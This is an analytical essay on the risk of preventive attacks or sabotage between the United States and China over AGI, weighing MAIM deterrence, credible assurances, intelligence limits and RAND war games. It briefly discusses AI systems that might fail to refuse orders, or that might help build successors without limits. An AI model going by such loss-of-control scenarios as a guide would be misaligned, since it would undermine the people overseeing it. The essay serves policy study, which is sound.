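A government with a small stake benefits from pretending to have a large one, so its rival has good reason to doubt the claim even when the stake really is large. The Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* reports 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Commentators still disagree about whether Russia was bluffing, and some think the threats kept Western countries from helping Ukraine win. Similarly, China could repeatedly claim that an American AGI would threaten its survival without convincing anyone in Washington.

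Ellsberg lists four ways to make a costly threat more plausible:

1. bind yourself irrevocably to carry it out;
2. put up something valuable that you will forfeit if you don't;
3. leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for you to do;
4. appear irrational or, as with Hitler, be irrational.

The last two may not require a large stake, but they make it harder for the victim to predict when the threatener will stop. The first two resemble what later writers call tying hands. Slantchev distinguishes tying hands, which hurts a state only if it fails to carry out its threat or promise, from sinking costs, which the state bears whatever happens.

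China could make its threat more credible by publicly naming an American capability that it would attack to prevent, because Xi would then look weak at home if he did nothing. It could also pay to evacuate research centers or put its missile forces on alert. A government that didn't much care about AGI would be less willing to do any of these things. The alert could also frighten the Americans into acting first, and that risk is part of why the alert would be believable.

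Cyberattacks are especially difficult to use as threats because, unlike missiles, they can stop working once they are revealed. If China proved that it could shut down an American data center, American engineers would find the weakness and fix it. But if China kept the method secret, Washington might not believe the threat.

Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, shows that when two states negotiate over two issues, even statements that carry no direct penalty for lying can sometimes reveal how much each state cares about each issue. One possible reason is that claiming to care most about one issue can weaken a state's position on the other. If Xi told Trump privately that AGI mattered more to him than Taiwan, Trump might demand more over Taiwan, so Xi would be reluctant to say this unless he meant it.

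### Why threats need assurances

A threat to attack unless the other side stops also requires a promise not to attack if it stops. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962 after Kennedy threatened force, but Kennedy also pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. If America expected China to sabotage American laboratories anyway, it would gain nothing by pausing.

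The leading country may also need to give an assurance. *Against racing to AGI* describes preventive war as especially plausible when a rival won't, or can't, credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make that promise credible. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and consider four kinds of costly signal.

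| Signal | When America pays | Example | Effect on a government that secretly wants to trample China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Restrains it if breaking the promise costs enough |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI systems respect sovereignty | None, because the money has gone either way |
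| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | None, for the same reason |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | AI chips held in another country as a deposit | Restrains it if the deposit is large enough |

Sunk costs can help show that a threat is serious, but they can't show China that an American government is peaceful. An aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a Chinese attack, because it could go on to dominate the world, so it would readily accept the same costs to look peaceful.

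Tying hands and reducible costs can make a promise credible without revealing a government's intentions. If an aggressive government expected to gain 100 from trampling China and to lose 120 by breaking its promise, it would keep the promise. If it expected to lose only 30, it would break the promise. Patell and Guest find that the promise would distinguish an aggressive government from a non-aggressive one only in a special case. In that case, the aggressive government fears that China will catch up, so it prefers fighting now to holding an advantage it has sworn not to use. It would then refuse to make a promise that it would lose too much by breaking.

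AGI makes the penalty hard to set, for two reasons. Patell and Guest call the first the power-shift problem. A penalty that hurts today might mean nothing to a country with a decisive advantage. If the American economy grew by 30% a year for ten years, a $1 trillion deposit would be worth less than one day's output. Foreign opinion would matter less to a country that no longer needed allies, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if it made them richer. China would expect a future America to act according to its power and interests at the time, which fits Press's view of threats.

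The second, the type-shift problem, is that a peaceful government may not stay peaceful. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's program to build nuclear weapons, and the United States lifted sanctions and restored relations. The Americans who rewarded him may have been sincere, but in 2011, under a different American president, NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him.

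In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from a preventive attack only if

p ≤ c / V_B

where p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c is the cost of the preventive conflict to the rival, and V_B is what the rival would lose by being trampled. If an attack would cost China 0.1 and being trampled would cost it 0.8, China should hold back only if p is at most 12.5%. Suppose each American presidential election had a 10% chance of producing an aggressive government. The chance that at least one of the next two would do so is 19%, already too high for China to feel safe.

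### Taking the option away

America could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might do this by building AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the government orders it. But developers don't yet know how to make systems refuse reliably. A future system might also design a weapon as a by-product of ordinary research, or help build a successor without these limits.

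Verification would be at least as hard. China would need to check the American systems it knew about and confirm that there were no others in secret data centers. America would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors look closely enough to do either, because they might learn how to build the systems.

Another idea is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Patell and Guest think a simpler limit might be easier to check, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. But such weapons would have to make up much of the American arsenal, or China would still worry about the rest. Patell and Guest also consider automatic punishments, such as cutting the power to important military data centers if America struck first. They don't expect Washington to accept anything so drastic today, and they don't argue that it should.

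More ordinary reforms would send a weaker signal. Congress could demand a larger say over the use of force, for example, but it would have to write the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Using an AI system to disable China's missiles in an afternoon might not count. New rules could also alarm Beijing by suggesting that AI weapons were closer than it had thought.

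Imperfect assurance may be enough. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance that an AI could provide a decisive advantage at 75%, the chance that America would get it at 80%, and the chance that America would then use it against them at 50%. Multiplying these gives a q of 30%, the figure in the starting case. If American measures reduced the last estimate from 50% to 20%, q would fall from 30% to 12%, and China's tolerable risk would fall from 12% to 4.8%. Beijing would then have much less reason to attack, even though it would still distrust Washington.

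The two sides could also promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes this but admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. He also proposes that the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. These measures would lower s, the share of the danger that an attack could remove, even if nobody believed the promises.

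### What China could offer in return

Patell and Guest leave open how other countries could demonstrate restraint. China's one commitment that looks relevant is its promise since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it supported this promise by storing most of its warheads separately from their missiles. American officials have never relied on this promise, and they have less reason to do so as China's arsenal grows. They also remember Xi saying in 2015 that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it later installed missiles.

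Some of the American options aren't available to China, which has no independent legislature that could block an attack and no opposition party that could campaign against a broken promise. Xi could stay in office longer than any American president, which might reduce the type-shift problem for a while. But few people could stop him if he changed his mind, and nobody knows who will succeed him.

A deposit might be more practical, and in a sense the United States already holds one from China. China has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, including roughly $700 billion in US government bonds. Beijing knows it could lose them because Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The power-shift problem applies here too, because a China with AGI could soon earn back the money. China could also sell the bonds first, and it has already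 been reducing its holdings.

AI chips would be a more painful deposit for China than for America because China has fewer of them. Beijing badly needs its best chips, so it would probably refuse to move a large share of them to a neutral country and use them remotely unless Washington relaxed its export controls in return.

China could also promise to publish the weights of its most capable models. Publishing them would come closer to a foreclosure guarantee than any pledge, because China couldn't monopolize an AGI that anyone could download. But Americans would need to know that it hadn't kept a better model for itself, and terrorists could use the published one too.

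Nearly all of these offers would be more convincing with inspections, which China has usually resisted in nuclear arms control. The Soviet Union also resisted them for decades, but in 1987 it agreed to let American inspectors visit its missile bases and station some people outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, where they stayed for 13 years. AI models would be harder to find, however, because a copy fits on a few hard drives, while those inspectors were looking for objects several meters long.

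## Check the result against expert estimates and crisis exercises

No country has openly attacked another to stop it from building AGI, so there is no record to compare with the estimates of what each side stands to lose. Expert forecasts and crisis exercises are a weaker test. If leaders would run large risks to stop a rival's AGI, people who have studied the problem should expect attacks, and players in an exercise should at least consider them.

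### The case for mutual sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the boldest forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens other states because the rival could either lose control of the system, endangering everyone, or keep control and dominate them. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project early, and a state that expects this should be deterred from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the United States and China, without any treaty.

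They expect states to begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centers would come later, but they think these probably wouldn't be needed. They want the two governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance and to build data centers far from cities. They also want both sides to leave the data centers open to attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses.

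MAIM's claim about survival is broader than its argument supports. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would upset it. Only the monopoly clearly threatens the independence of a nuclear power. But they predict that superpowers won't accept any large disadvantage in AI, even though the Soviet Union accepted one in computers for years.

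Game theory gives MAIM some support. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models a race in which the two sides sabotage each other even though both would grow more by cooperating. When the model also includes dangers that both sides fear, such as misuse and misalignment, sabotage is no longer inevitable and cooperation becomes possible.

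### Whether an attack would work

Mazarr thinks the threat isn't credible because, he writes, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He had criticized MAIM earlier with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to that earlier commentary in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too big and hot to bury easily. They also call security at most laboratories lax and think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

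The two sides have different tasks in mind. Delaying one project by six months is much easier than shutting down a rival's whole AI industry, which might take years of repeated attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that a state could cause a delay, but a delay is worth less to the attacker, who would have to use those months to catch up or reach an agreement.

Rehman and his colleagues also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that its rivals would be defending themselves. Their answer is reasonable if the state is seeking dominance. But an American laboratory trying to cure cancer or a Chinese one trying to automate factories might look like a bid for dominance from abroad.

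A threat must also give its target a reason to stop. The RAND commentary observed that a country that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well continue and hope its project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful because the racing country would have to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences.

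Their reply is a partial concession, because a threat that only slows a project wouldn't produce the stalemate MAIM predicts. To make stopping the better choice, an attack would have to threaten something worse than losing the project, such as war. A state might plausibly carry out covert sabotage, but that may not do enough harm to deter a rival. A missile attack would, but it is much harder to believe that anyone would order one.

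### What would trigger an attack

Mazarr sees no obvious point at which a government would decide to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps and to reach some fields well before others. Delaney adds that America could expand its data centers and training runs gradually, so that China never faced a clear moment to intervene.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a specific red line they call an intelligence recursion, which would begin when a huge number of AI systems started designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

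Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but AI can take over research gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. Neither government has publicly threatened force over this. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves concede that a threat tied to a threshold as empty as "AGI" would do little to shape a rival's expectations.

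MAIM works best if AI progress is fast enough to alarm a rival but slow enough for the rival to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that by most projections it would take months to years. If Mazarr is right that progress will be slower and more uneven than that, there may be no single moment frightening enough to justify an attack.

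### Whether anyone would see it coming

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the most detailed case against relying on intelligence agencies to track a rival's progress. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm might matter more. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress could also come in sudden bursts, at many laboratories at once. Arnold adds that spying could itself cause a crisis, since an agent monitoring a rival's progress may also be stealing its technology.

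He worries about mistakes in both directions. America might see China buying large numbers of chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new type of model and do nothing until China had superintelligence.

A calculation shows how common false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that China is close to a decisive breakthrough. American intelligence raises the alarm 80% of the time if China is close and 10% of the time if it isn't. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

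(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135

or about 30%. So seven alarms in ten would be false, even though the intelligence agencies were fairly good at their job. A president who understood this would want more evidence before attacking. If he waited for it, he might be too late in the case where the alarm was real.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that this would be true of any race to superintelligence and that the inspections they propose would help. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a policy but a weaker one of MAIM as a prediction, because a country can't reliably stop projects it can't see.

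### Delaney's 25%

Delaney separates the prediction from the policy and puts numbers on the prediction. He considers a case in which America leads and China tries to stop it:

- There is about a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if America alone develops superintelligence.
- If China expects this, there is about a 60% chance that it acts, delaying American AI by at least six months.
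- If China does act, there is about a 60% chance that America backs down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 by 0.6 gives about 25%. The three probabilities are one analyst's judgments, not survey results, but they make the argument easier to examine than a general claim that sabotage is likely or unlikely.

His figures also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and America doesn't back down. Delaney doesn't calculate this, though a president would probably ask about it first. This outcome needn't mean war, since America might just carry on in better-protected data centers.

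Delaney's calculation doesn't require the three steps to be independent, though he describes them as largely so. He estimates the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying such estimates is correct even if the steps affect one another. But that assumption is easy to forget. Someone who estimates the second step by picturing an average Chinese government, instead of one that already fears for its future, will get the wrong number.

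Errors of this kind move the answer by only a few points, as an example shows. Suppose there is an even chance that American progress looks alarming. If it does, China is 95% likely to expect disempowerment and 80% likely to act on that fear. If it doesn't, those figures are 45% and 40%. The averages are still 70% and 60%, but the chance that China both expects disempowerment and acts on that fear rises from 42% to 47%, which raises the final result from 25% to 28%. But Americans might also be less willing to stop when they seemed close to succeeding. If their chance of backing down was 40% when progress looked alarming and 80% when it didn't, the final result would fall to 22%.

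Expectations about America's response matter more. Delaney recognizes that China may be less likely to act if it expects America to escalate. Suppose greater resolve lowered the chance of America backing down to 20%, and China's awareness of this lowered the chance of China acting to 30%. China's chance of success would fall to about 4%, but the chance of China acting and America pressing on would still be 17% (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8). With these invented numbers, a tougher America would protect its AI project without making a confrontation any less likely.

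Delaney's definitions affect the answer too. He counts the second step as happening only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by six months. He would therefore count China as not acting if it attacked and failed, even if the attack started a war. He would do the same if the threat alone persuaded America not to race, although that would be MAIM's greatest success.

His first step also counts a China that merely stops being a great power. If it counted only the fall of the Party, 70% would be too high. But China would have more reason to act on a fear of the Party's fall, so the second figure might rise to 80%. With a first figure of, say, 35%, the result would be 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 17%.

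The 70% is also a forecast that Chinese leaders will change their minds. Delaney expects them to become much more aware of AI's potential in the coming years, but he thinks influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese views find no sense that a strategic disaster is approaching. If the first figure were 20% today, the result would be 7%.

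### The same case with the countries reversed

Delaney says the same logic could apply if China led and America tried to stop it, but he gives no figures for that case, so each step would need a new estimate.

American officials have heard more about superintelligence from their own companies, so they might be quicker to expect disempowerment, but they also have many more warheads for an enemy to find. The first figure could reasonably stay at 70%. The second might rise to 70% because America has a longer military reach and China is short of chips.

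The third step changes most. Delaney expects America to back down partly because its government answers to voters who care more about avoiding nuclear war than about a decisive advantage. Xi doesn't face voters. He has also promised national rejuvenation, and giving in to an American attack would look like another foreign humiliation. Suppose the chance of China backing down is 40%.

| Outcome | America leads, China tries to stop it (Delaney's figures) | China leads, America tries to stop it (invented figures) |
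|---|---|---|
| The side behind doesn't expect disempowerment | 30% | 30% |
| It expects disempowerment but doesn't delay the leader | 28% | 21% |
| It delays the leader, who presses on | 17% | 29% |
| It delays the leader, who backs down | 25% | 20% |

On these numbers, an American attempt would be less likely to end in a Chinese retreat and considerably more likely to end in a confrontation. Most of the added risk comes from the guess about how likely Xi is to back down. If he were as likely to do so as Delaney thinks America is, the chance of a confrontation would be about 20%. Xi might well prefer to retreat, since losing a war could end Party rule and he controls the media that would explain the retreat to the public.

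A comparison of Chinese and American stakes leaves out the danger that other countries could attack. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little hope of competing.

### The side that is ahead may be more dangerous

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) find that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, though they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They developed a set of factors that make preventive war more or less likely and used three scenarios to consider how such a war might begin. Their finding differs from the analysis so far, in which the likely attacker is the country that is behind, since it fears what the leader will do.

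RAND later published a revised version, which Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, summarized in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. In his summary, the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Clark sees a dilemma, because convincing politicians that AI will be extremely powerful may make war more likely, but keeping them ignorant seems crazy to him.

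It makes sense that a country with a monopoly on AGI might be more tempted to attack. It would know AGI was possible because it would already have one. It could use the system to plan the attack and defend against retaliation. It would also know that its advantage might disappear within months. In the tolerable-risk formula, both the chance of losing the stake and the share of that danger an attack could remove would be higher than for a country still guessing whether AGI was possible.

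The history of nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Each time, a country with nuclear weapons attacked one without them. Iran, which had none, bombed the same Iraqi reactor in 1980 but did little damage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but that example is closer to an AGI monopolist attacking a follower than to a frightened follower attacking the leader.

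The parallel is limited because Iraq, Syria and Iran couldn't destroy Washington or Tel Aviv with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States could each retaliate. The United States also did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, even though people including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, argued for threatening war.

China's leaders might have more to lose from an American AGI, but that doesn't mean China is more likely than the United States to attack. An American president with a seven-month monopoly on AGI might have less at stake in his own view and still find it easier to attack, particularly if he thought AGI had made retaliation unlikely. Chinese leaders who understood this would have reason to fear an American attack on their laboratories as well as their own decline.

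### What American players did

RAND has tested American decisions directly in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants play senior US National Security Council officials, with someone acting as national security advisor, and recommend a response to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots.

The players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American AI company told them it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

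Players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they debated what America would lose if China crossed the threshold first. They often wanted to speed up American companies by investing in them and relaxing energy rules, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. A military attack on China does not appear in the main findings.

The players disagreed over how much danger they were in. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or accelerate America's. Players who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

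All of them had the same information about China, so their beliefs about AGI explain much of the difference. This supports the view that an analyst can't infer a government's willingness to take risks from its official interests alone. A president might get opposite advice about the same Chinese program depending on who was advising.

The exercise is weaker evidence about how the same officials would behave in a real crisis. Players may be bolder than real officials because they know that nobody will die, or more cautious because no enemy is shooting at them. The scenario also included an American company that claimed to have AGI already. Players who had seen only a Chinese success might have considered harsher measures. RAND ran another scenario four times in the same format, again with participants playing American officials.

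### Evidence about Beijing

In Two Moonshots, the Chinese leadership appeared only as the subject of an intelligence report, so the results can't show what Chinese leaders would do. In other games, Americans played Chinese leaders, but that is still weak evidence of how the real leaders would act. An American playing Xi won't go to prison if his colleagues remove him, and he hasn't spent forty years rising through the Party. He may also act on the American theories the game is supposed to test.

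Such players are sometimes right. In the Pentagon's Sigma war games of 1964, Americans playing North Vietnam's leaders kept matching American escalation instead of giving in to bombing, much as Hanoi later did. But the games didn't lead the officials running the war to change course, and nobody could have known in advance that the players had guessed correctly.

China specialists would probably do better than generalists. In October 2025 the Hoover Institution held a panel where experts on China and on crisis simulation discussed how AI could calm or worsen a US-China crisis, but they did not run a game. Chinese exercises, or surveys of Chinese officials and military officers, would be even better evidence if the participants felt free to answer honestly.

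Western analysts disagree about how Chinese experts view the AI competition. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese security analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. Mazarr describes Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Both could be right if the security services are more worried than the experts who speak in public.

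### How disbelief could turn into alarm

Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, but may also be less likely to start a preventive war. An evident intelligence explosion could change their minds and make them willing to run risks like those Kennedy ran in 1962.

Most of the danger could therefore come from a few unusual situations. Suppose there is a 90% chance that leaders stay calm, in which case the risk of war is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that they become alarmed, in which case it is 10%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1.1%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the case where leaders become alarmed. An expert could therefore be right that war is unlikely even if a president later faces a crisis as dangerous as Kennedy's.

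The Cuban missile crisis shows that a leader's estimate of the danger can go from very low to near certainty in a morning. On September 19, 1962, American intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. On the morning of October 16, Kennedy learned of photographs showing the missile sites, and six days later he announced a naval blockade.

Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that existing measures of its abilities are unreliable. The Chinese and American governments could therefore reach different conclusions about who was ahead, and each might enter a crisis expecting to win. One of them might also have suffered a cyberattack without knowing it.

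The crisis might begin over Taiwan rather than a laboratory. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and his co-authors think an AI race would make a confrontation over the island more likely to end in war. During that war, a leader might bomb a data center that he would never have started a war over. Delaney says attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun.
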